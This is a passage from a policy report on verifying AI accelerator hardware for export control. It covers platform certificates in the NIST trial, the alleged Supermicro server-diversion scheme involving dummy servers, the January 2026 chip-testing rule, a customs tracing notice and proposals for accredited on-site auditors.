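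The administrator starts the new laptop over the network from a prepared operating system that includes a HIRS program called the provisioner. The provisioner reads the EK certificate from the TPM, takes an inventory of the hardware and firmware, and sends both to the HIRS server with a request for a certificate.

The server checks that the EK certificate leads back to a TPM maker on its list, and does the same for the platform certificate and the computer's maker. It then compares the machine's hardware inventory with the manufacturers, models and serial numbers in the platform certificate. If all the checks pass, HIRS issues a certificate for a signing key in that TPM. In the trial, scripts then entered the machine in the organisation's inventory under a unique identifier.

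The certificate that HIRS issues is also an endorsement, made by the owner. Other systems in the organisation can challenge the TPM's signing key and accept the machine without comparing its parts again. But they need to know what HIRS checked, because an administrator can switch individual checks on or off, according to the project's description, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*. With the platform check off, HIRS would issue a certificate without checking the machine's parts.

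HIRS can now also check firmware by comparing the TPM's signed measurements against a signed list from the computer's manufacturer. To check parts, it still relies on what the parts report, as SCV does. The NSA describes HIRS as a prototype for testing and development, not for production. Support for version 2.0 platform certificates, which can hold public keys for individual parts, is still in development.

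### What the testers changed

The NIST team created mismatches to test whether the checks would detect a swapped component. When the team gave Intel's software a different computer's data file, the check failed, as it should. It also failed with the wrong platform certificate. For HIRS, the team enrolled a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and then changed its virtual hardware. The monitoring system detected the change.

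These tests show that the software compares lists correctly and that an alert reaches the administrator, but not how the software performs against a real replacement part, especially one with copied identifiers. The team carried out one physical test, in which they removed the cover of an HP laptop. A sensor detected this, and the laptop locked itself until an administrator released it. Diamond and colleagues state that their analysis was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which testers try to defeat a system as a real attacker would.

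The trial is better evidence on whether one procedure can handle certificates from different companies. The team fitted certificates from four companies into one procedure for receiving machines, even though they came from different places and needed different programs. An inspector who handles many brands would have to do the same.

### Where HPE's and Intel's schemes differ

HPE adds two keys of its own to the server's TPM, one to give the server a permanent identity and one to sign the TPM's measurements. HPE signs certificates for both keys, and its checking program verifies these certificates along with the parts list. A verifier can therefore recognise an HPE server by challenging a key in the TPM that HPE certified, whereas Dell's program challenges a key in iDRAC. HPE's keys do not protect against a broken TPM, because they are stored in the same chip as the endorsement key.

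In Intel's scheme, Transparent Supply Chain, the computer's manufacturer runs an Intel program in its factory and uploads the results, and Intel signs them. The trial included Lenovo and HP laptops that had gone through this process. Intel's signature can show that nobody has altered the data since the upload, but because Intel does not examine the machine itself, false data from the manufacturer would also get a valid signature.

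Intel also provides more detail than the others. Besides the platform certificate, the customer downloads a file that lists part numbers, batch and lot numbers, and where parts came from. An investigator could use this to trace a faulty or stolen batch. Because the customer gets the documents from Intel's portal, whoever holds the machine can't offer an old certificate and hide a newer one, as long as someone has reported the change to Intel.

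A repair brings out a further difference, which concerns who may change the list:

- **HIRS:** The owner signs a delta certificate for the new part.
- **Intel:** The owner uploads the new configuration, and Intel signs new documents.
- **Dell servers:** A Dell technician records the new configuration with special tools, and the Dell authority that signed the original certificate signs the new one.

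All of these processes suit an owner who is worried about thieves, but some are weaker than others for a regulator who is worried about the owner. Under HIRS or Intel's process, an owner who had sold an accelerator could describe the server without it and obtain valid paperwork. Under the process that NIST describes for Dell, the owner would also have to deceive or recruit a technician. Dell has since let more people record changes. Dell (2026) describes a delta certificate for authorised changes, such as an added network card, made by its partners and by system integrators.

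Seagate's hard drives were the only parts that did more than report identifiers. Each drive has a private key and a certificate from Seagate that contains the drive's serial number. Intel's program sent each drive a timestamp, the drive signed it, and the program checked the signature against Seagate's root. A timestamp is easier to predict than a random number, so someone with earlier access to the drive might have collected signatures for future times. A separate check of the drive's firmware used 16 random bytes, which prevents this.

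The drives show that a parts list does not always need to contain public keys. If the list contains a drive's serial number, and the drive's maker has signed a certificate linking that number to a key, a verifier can challenge the key and compare the number in the certificate with the one in the list. A drive with a copied serial number would fail this check because it would lack a matching key certified by Seagate. The same check would work for an accelerator if its maker's certificate included the serial number in the server maker's list, though it would still require software to send the challenge.

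### GPU servers in 2025 and 2026

Dell lists SCV as a feature of most of its current AI servers. Dell (2025) lists it for the XE9780, which has eight NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs, and for the older XE9680, which can have eight H100s. Dell's March 2026 specification sheet, *PowerEdge XE series*, also lists it for the XE9785 and several liquid-cooled and smaller models.

The sheet has no entry for security features under the XE9712 and XE8712, which combine NVIDIA's Grace processors with four Blackwell Ultra GPUs, so it is unclear whether they support SCV. The published scheme keeps both the certificate and its key in iDRAC. The XE9712 uses a different management controller, so Dell would have to adapt SCV for it.

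A server on the list may arrive without a certificate. Dell's October 2020 guide requires a separate SCV licence, and the NIST report describes SCV as something PowerEdge servers can ship with.

Dell's guides also don't make clear what the certificate contains about the GPUs. The 2020 guide covered main boards, processors, memory, power supplies, hard drives, network cards, iDRAC and the TPM. None of these categories obviously includes an accelerator. A later Dell guide, for SCV versions 1.5 to 1.8, adds "PCIe add-on cards", which may cover GPUs that come as expansion cards, such as the H100 NVL in Dell's XE7745. The H100s in an XE9680 are instead modules on a shared board, and the later guide's component list does not mention GPUs.

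Dell's published component lists and specification sheets do not specify whether the certificate identifies an accelerator by serial number or by public key. Dell says only that the certificate contains unique component IDs. Dell's documentation page for the product, *Secured Component Verification (SCV)*, shows release notes for version 2.9.0 dated September 2026, so the component lists may have changed.

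Dell appears to have begun addressing the weakness NCC Group found. The industry has since adopted the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for one component in a server to challenge another. Dell says that iDRAC uses SPDM to verify the identity, firmware and configuration of Dell's storage controllers and of supported input and output devices. Dell's SCV guide now has a chapter on an SPDM feature, so NCC Group's finding that only iDRAC had its identity certificate in the inventory may be out of date. In its account of SPDM, Dell does not list GPUs among the devices that iDRAC verifies.

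Without GPU keys in the certificate, a customer could run two separate checks on an XE9680. SCV would test iDRAC and compare the reported parts, and NVIDIA's attestation would show that the server has eight genuine H100s. If someone had swapped one H100 for another genuine one during transport, NVIDIA's check would still pass. Whether SCV detected the swap would depend on what Dell had recorded about the original, as in the example of eight accelerators.

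Newer Dell servers also make it harder to move a TPM. The TPM was a plug-in module up to the 16th generation, but Dell solders it in place from the 17th generation on. In the XE9780 it sits on a mezzanine card, a smaller board that plugs into a larger one, so a technician might still be able to move the TPM to another server by moving the card.

The NIST trial does not show whether GPU servers from HPE, Lenovo or Supermicro carry comparable certificates. HPE contributed a ProLiant DL360, a general-purpose server. Lenovo's only machine in the trial was a laptop, and Supermicro did not take part. A buyer could ask any of these companies for a sample certificate and check whether it lists the accelerators and their identifiers.

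Dell designed SCV for buyers who want to know whether someone tampered with their server. An export regulator would want to check on the buyer, who runs the program on an operating system they chose. A dishonest buyer could alter the program to report a match. The regulator could instead challenge iDRAC and the TPM over the server's management interface, which according to NCC Group supports remote attestation of both. Correct answers would show that those two components were still responding, but the GPUs could be somewhere else.

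## The dummy servers: an inspection that relied on labels

If inspectors look only at labels, a dishonest buyer can deceive them without altering any checking software. US prosecutors describe such a deception in a criminal case over AI servers from Supermicro, a large American integrator.

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant.

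### The alleged scheme

In the U.S. Department of Justice release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user so that Supermicro would approve the sales.

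The indictment covers servers with NVIDIA's B200, H100 and H200 GPUs, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Exporting these to China requires a licence, which neither the defendants nor Supermicro had.

According to the release, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this purchase total as the amount diverted. The release says that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it gives no exact total for the amount diverted over the whole period.

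As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly responded by trying to get the holds lifted. Chang is also alleged to have helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

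The defendants allegedly also filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's products. The real servers had already gone to China. Some of the replicas were in a rented warehouse for Supermicro's audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly used some of them again that December, when an officer from the US Department of Commerce came to check that the exported servers were still there.

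Before the officer's visit, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas. They used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and their boxes, then repacked the replicas in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. According to AsiaOne, the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the officer during the inspection.

The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection and does not say whether it succeeded. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in a published letter that the schemes had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Supermicro, 2026).

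### The case in December 2026

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts. One of them, conspiracy to obstruct justice, was not among the three charges announced in March. The plea is part of a deal with prosecutors, but Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the details of any cooperation remain undisclosed. The court is due to sentence Sun in September 2027.

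Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang had not appeared in court by October. Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang did, and the law presumes both innocent.

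### Three checks on a replica

The Justice Department's release mentions no cryptographic test at either inspection. Suppose an inspector had come to the warehouse with a list of the serial numbers sold to Company-1 and could read the labels, challenge the GPUs, or use the servers' platform certificates.

A replica passes a label check if its sticker has the right number, so opening every box instead of a few makes no difference. A second inspector from another organisation doesn't help much either, since the same stickers can fool both. If Supermicro's auditors and the Commerce officer had each signed a statement that the servers were in the warehouse, a regulator would have had two genuinely signed statements that were both false.

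The inspector has to get the server running to challenge its GPUs. The replicas in the indictment didn't work, so trying to turn them on would have been enough to expose them. Cryptography is needed to detect better replicas. For example, someone could put a cheap computer inside the case and program it to start up, show Supermicro's logo and report eight H100s with the right serial numbers. This replica would pass a quick look at the screen but fail a challenge, because it would have no key that NVIDIA had certified.

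Powering up thousands of servers in a warehouse would take a long time, but the inspector can test a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the servers are replicas, the chance that *n* random picks from a large stock are all genuine is (1 − *f*)^*n*. When half are replicas, the chance that ten tests find none is less than one in a thousand. When one in ten is a replica, the inspector needs 44 tests for a 99% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the inspector picks the servers. If Company-1 controlled an auditor's access, the auditor could have ended up testing only a few genuine servers near the door.

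A correct answer shows that a genuine H100 is present, but it might not be one Company-1 bought. Company-1 could borrow servers from another firm for the day. It could also keep a few real ones and move them around the warehouse between tests, with a new sticker each time. The inspector can detect reused servers by recording each chip's public key, because the same keys would appear more than once. To detect borrowed servers, the inspector needs to know which keys belong to the servers Company-1 bought.

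A platform certificate can supply that link, because it ties a server's serial number to the key in its TPM. None of the accounts of the case mentions such certificates. Even if Supermicro had issued one for each server, Company-1 could have kept a copy after the server left and shown it beside a replica with a matching sticker. Checking the certificate alone would therefore have been little better than checking the label. The inspector would also have had to challenge the server's TPM, which a replica would lack.

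The table shows which deceptions would get past each check, assuming that nobody can forward the challenges to real hardware elsewhere.

| What is in the warehouse | Labels | Certificate as a document | Challenge to the GPUs | Certificate plus challenge to the TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-working replica | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A borrowed genuine server with a changed sticker | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
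| The right server with its GPUs removed | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The last row matters because a smuggler may take only the GPUs, which are the parts under export control, and leave the rest of the server behind. An inspector who challenged both the TPM and the GPUs would detect all three deceptions. But someone could still put borrowed GPUs in the right server unless the certificate also contained the original GPUs' public keys.

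### When the server maker gains from the sale

The inspector would depend on Supermicro for these certificates, and one of the defendants, Liaw, co-founded the company and owned 2.6% of it, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. An integrator earns money from a server whether it stays with the declared buyer or goes to China. If an honest statement about the buyer would block a large order, the people making the sale have a reason to want a dishonest one.

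This can happen even if the company as a whole is a victim, as Supermicro says it was. According to prosecutors, the compliance staff tried to stop shipments while a board member and a manager worked to release them. An inspector could not tell from a signature in the company's name which side had prevailed.

In 2024, a Supermicro board member led an internal review of 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of any diversion. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was under way at the time and that Liaw was on the board. The finding may still have been accurate for those 11 transactions, since Gerut does not say whether any of them involved Company-1.

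After a second investigation, Supermicro (2026) announced in August that it had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. This time the investigators examined the transactions in the indictment. Independent directors led the work, with an outside law firm and forensic accountants, but the company published few details.

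The conflict would remain if the chipmaker did the inspections. In a separate case in August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an NVIDIA worker, over 74 Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China. Authorities seized another 56 at the border, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). Focus Taiwan reports that, for orders of more than eight servers, sales and technical staff from NVIDIA and the server maker were supposed to inspect the customer's site. The defendants allegedly concealed that the site lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers. The rule relied partly on salespeople, whose employers stood to gain from a favourable result.

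### Whether a factory certificate would still help

A supporter of platform certificates could reply that this conflict hardly affects a certificate signed in the factory. Buyers in China wanted genuine servers, so a smuggler had no reason to falsify the parts list. The integrator would sign the certificate before the diversion, and it would remain an accurate record of what left the factory. Someone in sales who later joined a smuggling scheme could not change it without access to the signing key. An inspector could therefore use it to expose replicas even if the whole sales department was corrupt.

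This reply holds for the parts list, and such a certificate would have worked against the replicas in the indictment. But an integrator may also sign statements about the buyer, where the incentive to lie is much stronger. According to the prosecutors' account, a statement that Supermicro had delivered the servers to Company-1 would have been true on the day of delivery, but a statement that Company-1 was the end user would have been false from the start. A statement after the August 2025 audit that the servers were still in the warehouse would also have been false, even if the auditor believed it.

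The integrator can also issue new certificates after the sale. Suppose an insider reports that a diverted server's main board and TPM were replaced, and the integrator signs a new certificate linking the server's serial number to the TPM in a cheap machine at the warehouse. That machine would pass the TPM challenge, and every signature would be genuine. It would still fail a challenge to its GPUs, because the integrator cannot create keys that NVIDIA has certified.

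How easily an insider could do this depends on who can request a replacement certificate and what proof they must provide. A salesperson might need help from the staff who handle repairs. Supermicro says it disciplined or dismissed employees in technical support, sales and business development for breaking company rules, but it does not say that any of them helped divert servers.

A regulator could reduce the risk by collecting the certificates when the servers are exported and keeping its own copies. Company-1 couldn't then choose which documents to show or quietly replace them. If the integrator later issued a new certificate, the inspector could compare it with the original and ask to see the failed board. The regulator would also need a complete list of the exported servers, because an inspector won't look for a server that the integrator left off the list.

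Even an honest certificate and a complete list would not reveal where a missing server went, because the server would answer the same challenges correctly in China. The inspector can discover that it is missing only by asking for it where it is supposed to be.

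## Independent testing and customs tracing at the US border

A company selling a server has a reason to vouch for whatever the sale requires. An independent laboratory has less at stake, and in January 2026 the US government required one to test certain AI chips before they go to China. In September, US customs asked the public how it might trace goods entering the country. Both steps involve outside bodies in vouching for hardware at a border, but neither creates a record of which individual chips crossed it.

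### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. It had presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced AI chips going to China. It now decides case by case for chips below two limits:

- **Total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000:** TPP is a chip's peak computing speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
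- **Memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second:** This is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

The Bureau gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and the Bureau still presumes that it will refuse shipments from other countries. H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before they can go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US raised tariffs in parallel on chips covered by the same performance thresholds. The tariff on an H200 that comes in for inspection is 25%.

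To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must:

- report how many units it has shipped to US customers, and give the chip's specifications;
- show that the exports won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers;
- show that the total TPP exported to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received of the same product;
- confirm that no military, military-intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them;
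- describe how the buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the chips;
- list any remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries;
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that it won't pass trained models to undisclosed users without permission;
- have an independent laboratory review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

Only the last condition involves an outside signer. The exporter vouches for the rest, and gets much of its information about the buyer from the buyer. The Bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts by whatever method it thinks appropriate.

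### Who tests, and what they measure

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo, may control it. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, or gain anything from the export beyond its fee.

This makes the laboratory more independent than the sales staff who were supposed to inspect customers' sites in the Taiwan case. But the exporter chooses the laboratory, which has some reason to please the exporter if it wants repeat business. The rule requires expertise but no formal accreditation. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Disqualification suspends case-by-case review for the exporters that use the laboratory until they name another.

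The laboratory must confirm that four specifications are at or below the figures in the licence application: TPP, memory bandwidth, the amount of memory in the chip's package, and interconnect bandwidth, which is the total rate at which data can enter and leave the chip. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the laboratory doesn't have to confirm it. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule lists no security test, so a laboratory can comply without examining the chip's firmware or identity key.

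It is hard to prove by testing that a chip is no faster than a stated limit. A bench test shows only that the chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test. Firmware could be limiting its speed, and someone could later replace that firmware. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to study the chip's design as well as run it. Memory capacity is easier to confirm because it depends on parts physically in the package. The rule leaves the method to the laboratory.

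The laboratory must review every shipment but does not have to test every chip. The Bureau's explanation of the rule allows the laboratory to choose a representative sample and sets no minimum size. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 exceed the limit, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The laboratory would need to test about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

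Before the shipment leaves, the exporter must send the Bureau the laboratory's certification that the capabilities described in the application are accurate. The certification doesn't have to include serial numbers, public keys or a list of the chips tested. In late August 2026, CustomsMobile, a site that republishes customs and trade regulations, carried the testing condition with the same wording.

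### Certifying a type and certifying a unit

Chips, like cars, can be certified as a model or as individual units. A regulator can approve a car model after testing a few examples, but a roadside inspector checking whether a particular car is safe needs a record tied to that car's own number. For chips, a type certificate might state that the H200 performs within a certain limit. A unit certificate might state that the laboratory tested the chip with public key K on March 3 and that it performed within that limit.

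The January rule falls between the two, since the laboratory certifies a particular shipment based on a sample. But nothing in the required certification ties it to the chips in that shipment. If someone replaced some of the chips on the way to the airport, the certification would still be genuine and the paperwork would still match.

This may be good enough for one of the rule's purposes. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) interprets the test as a way to ensure that only chips within the technical limits leave the country. If the concern is that China might get chips better than the H200, it matters little which H200s it gets.

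Enforcing the conditions on buyers and quantities, by contrast, means tracking individual chips. Suppose an investigator finds an H200 in a Chinese military laboratory. With only a type certificate, the investigator can't tell whether a licensed buyer passed the chip on or a smuggler brought it in. With a list of the public keys in each licensed shipment, the investigator could tell, provided they could get the chip to sign a challenge. The Bureau could also use such lists to count exports towards the 50% cap, instead of starting from the exporter's figures.

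This would add little work, because a laboratory already has to power up each chip it tests and could read the chip's public key, send a challenge and record the result in the same session. For the untested chips, NVIDIA could supply the keys it certified at the factory, and the laboratory could check its sample against that list. The laboratory would still have to trust NVIDIA for most of the chips, but anyone falsifying the list couldn't know in advance which entries the laboratory would check.

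### H200 exports up to December 2026

The United States approved sales much faster than China let the chips in. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the Bureau, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, adds that Kessler was describing exports to both mainland China and Hong Kong.

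Larger deliveries followed in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. China was admitting the chips under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The US licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

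By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The report relies on unnamed sources and cites no published order from Chinese customs. It attributes the restriction to Beijing's reluctance to depend on American technology, and mentions no objection to the US tests. NVIDIA doesn't seem to expect a quick change, as its outlook for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

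Unit records would be useful for checking the stockpile. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips exported there under the January policy should already have passed the laboratory stage. AsiaOne also reports that small quantities of chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. An inspector in a Hong Kong warehouse with a list of keys could install a random sample of the chips in a test server and check whether they were the licensed ones. With just the certification that the rule requires, the inspector could only count boxes and confirm the model.

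The test also does not show who receives the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports an investigation that found empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers, none of which a laboratory test would have revealed. Government staff have to catch such problems when they review the application, and they may have had little time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed them to speed up H200 approvals.

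The quality of the laboratories' work is harder to judge. The rule requires exporters to give the Bureau the laboratory's name and its certification, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them or to disclose how many chips the laboratory tested.

### The customs notice

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026) is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking about goods entering the United States. The notice, published on September 2, 2026, allows 90 days for comments before the agency decides whether to draft a rule. It imposes no obligations, and the agency would have to publish a proposed rule before it could adopt a final one.

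The notice follows a June 2026 executive order on customs enforcement. Its main target is illegal transshipment, in which a trader sends goods through a third country to hide their origin and avoid duties. The notice contains 64 questions, most of them about three kinds of information.

The first is paperwork from the exporting country, such as export declarations, invoices, packing lists and export licences. Customs could check these against the importer's declaration for differences in value or quantity. Customs asks how an importer could show that a document is exactly what the foreign authority received, and whether it should check with that authority directly.

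The second is the identity of the companies involved. Importers now give a manufacturer code built from a name and address, but several companies can end up with the same code, and a company's code can change. Customs has been testing four commercial identifiers that could supplement or replace the code. It also asks whether importers should name the final recipient of the goods.

One question in this part is whether importers could provide a "product-level identifier" for each shipment, such as a model number, a style number or key specifications. This would identify the type of chip, so all the chips in a shipment of 10,000 H200s could share one identifier.

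The third is tracing technology. Customs asks what tools companies use, how they verify the data, what role AI has and whether small businesses could afford the tools. It also asks what technologies can assign "unique entity identifiers" and "tamper-proof credentials documenting the movement of goods". The notice uses "entity" elsewhere to mean a company, so Customs is probably not asking for an identifier for each item. A tamper-proof credential protects only the record, so, like a signed statement about a server, it would still have to be reliably linked to the goods.

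The notice doesn't single out electronics and mentions only medical products as possibly needing special consideration. It includes a question about whether importers should have to submit foreign export documents for categories of imports that pose a grave risk to national security. AI chips could conceivably fall into such a category, but the question is about risks from goods entering the United States, while the concern with AI chips is mostly about where they go afterwards.

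### What a registry of chips could take from each

A registry that links each chip to an owner and a location could use some of this information. The middle column of the table below includes the exporter's licence application and the laboratory's certification. The last column shows what customs might collect if it required answers to its questions.

| Registry entry | Export licence and laboratory test | Customs proposals |
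|---|---|---|
| Model and performance | Yes, with a sample tested independently | Model number or key specifications |
| Identity of each chip | No | No |
| Owner | The buyer, as the exporter describes it | The importer and perhaps the final recipient |
| Location | A description of the buyer's physical security | Perhaps a delivery address |
| Later moves and resales | No | No |

The main missing entry is each chip's identity. The other entries describe the shipment as a whole, so nobody can match them to a particular chip once the shipment has been split up.

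H200s bound for China offer an unusual chance to fill this gap because they enter through US customs, pass through a laboratory, and leave under export controls. If customs collected a list of the chips' public keys at entry and the exporter submitted another before departure, the Bureau could compare the lists to see whether any chips had gone missing or been added in between. The laboratory could test a sample to check whether the listed keys were in real chips. The comparison would work only for chips that take this route, not for those that go from Taiwan to data centres elsewhere in Asia.

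Even a complete list of keys would track chips only as far as the US border. The January rule does not require an audit after export, and the customs notice covers only imports. To keep the registry accurate, someone in the destination country would have to confirm that the chips had arrived and report any later sale.

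## Accredited auditors and the Chip Security Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people who could make such checks abroad. One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the Bureau makes about 1,500 checks a year across all the goods it controls, according to Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026). Commerce Department auditors found that regulators did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up, as Salehi reports in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026).

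Private companies could do some of this work. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten kinds of checks that could start within about a year. They say the Bureau, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by the Bureau could do the checks, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. For visits to data centres, they name only the Bureau and accredited auditors, which excludes the exporter, who profits from the sale.

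### An inspection, step by step

The on-site inspection that Avellar and Grunewald propose has four steps:

1. **Documents:** Before the visit, the company holding the chips sends the inspector its export licence, a statement of what it uses the chips for, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspector.
2. **Inventory:** At the site, the inspector checks the identity of those staff, counts the chips, and compares the serial numbers of a random sample with the numbers reported to the Bureau.
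3. **Evidence:** The inspector takes photographs that record the time and place, adds screenshots of the company's inventory records, and uploads everything to a Bureau database.
4. **Report:** The inspector lists how many chips they verified and their serial numbers, describes any discrepancies and the company's explanations, and recommends whether to investigate further.

Part of the second step responds to the replica servers in the Supermicro case, where one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Inspectors should also test that equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

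Because a cheater may be able to forge serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger version of the second step, in which the inspector screens chips by serial number and then confirms the result by challenging a powered-on chip. A challenge takes longer than reading a label, so an inspector would probably do fewer of them.

The inspector should choose some of those chips at random. If they challenge only chips with suspicious labels, they will miss a careful forger, whose labels will all look right. The documents in the first step don't include the public keys that the inspector would need to recognise a borrowed chip, but NVIDIA could supply the keys.

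The list may be unreliable. The Bureau knows from licence applications and export filings how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data-centre operators that the Bureau has approved under a special programme must keep them and report twice a year. Any other owner who had sold 500 chips could leave them off the list, and the inspector would still find every chip listed. Comparing the list with export filings could reveal the shortfall, but not if the owner bought the chips from a reseller whose sales the filings don't show.

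An inspector without a good list can still find signs of a violation. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a company has bought more chips than its building can hold, someone has probably broken the rules.

### Who hires the auditor

Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, the importer would have to hire an accredited auditor for certain classes of goods, including AI chips. The Bureau could make this a condition of an export licence. It could also create a licence exception, so that an importer who used an approved auditor would not need a licence. The exception would appeal to importers, but the Bureau would have to rely more on the auditor, because no official would have reviewed the sale in advance.

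The auditor could be a large accountancy firm, a testing and inspection company such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, a manufacturer, or a new company that specialises in this work. A manufacturer would know the hardware best, but would have the same conflict of interest as Supermicro if it audited its own customers.

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that if auditors made about 70 visits a month for every million AI chips, going more often to sites with more chips, they would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

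These figures imply 840 visits a year at about $3,000 each. The cost is very small compared with the value of the chips, but 840 visits is more than half the number of checks the Bureau now makes each year for all goods. This may be why Avellar and Grunewald, given the Bureau's limited resources, consider on-site inspections too costly for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

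A budget of $3,000 also limits what the inspector can do. In a working data centre, the servers are already running, and challenging a few dozen chips need not take long. In a warehouse, someone would have to unpack each server and power it up first. Aarne and Grunewald expect competition to make auditing cheaper and treat their estimate as an upper bound, but an auditor can also save money by inspecting less carefully.

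An importer with something to hide would look for a lenient auditor. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a manager arranged a "friendly" one. The proposal's main protection is that the Bureau would accredit the auditors and approve each one's audit plan, so a client couldn't bargain for fewer visits than the plan requires. The Bureau could penalise an auditor that didn't carry out its plan. It could presumably withdraw accreditation too, since Aarne and Grunewald compare the scheme to an existing programme in which the Bureau vets companies and can revoke their authorisations.

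This discipline works best against an auditor who skips visits. An auditor who makes every visit and reads the labels but misses the replicas is harder to punish, unless the approved plan also specifies how to examine a chip. If the plan required the auditor to challenge a random sample of chips and keep the signed answers, the Bureau could check afterwards that the auditor had done so. The Bureau could also revisit a few sites itself, or assign auditors instead of letting importers choose them, though the importer could still pay the fee.

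### What the auditor's report would certify

Under this proposal, an auditor verifies who is using the chips and that nobody has moved them to an illegal location, and tells the Bureau about any evidence of a violation. During a visit, the auditor can see only that a certain number of servers are in a building and that a few of them pass a closer inspection. The auditor infers from that sample that all the importer's chips are where they should be, and the reliability of that inference depends on the accuracy of the list from which the auditor drew the sample.

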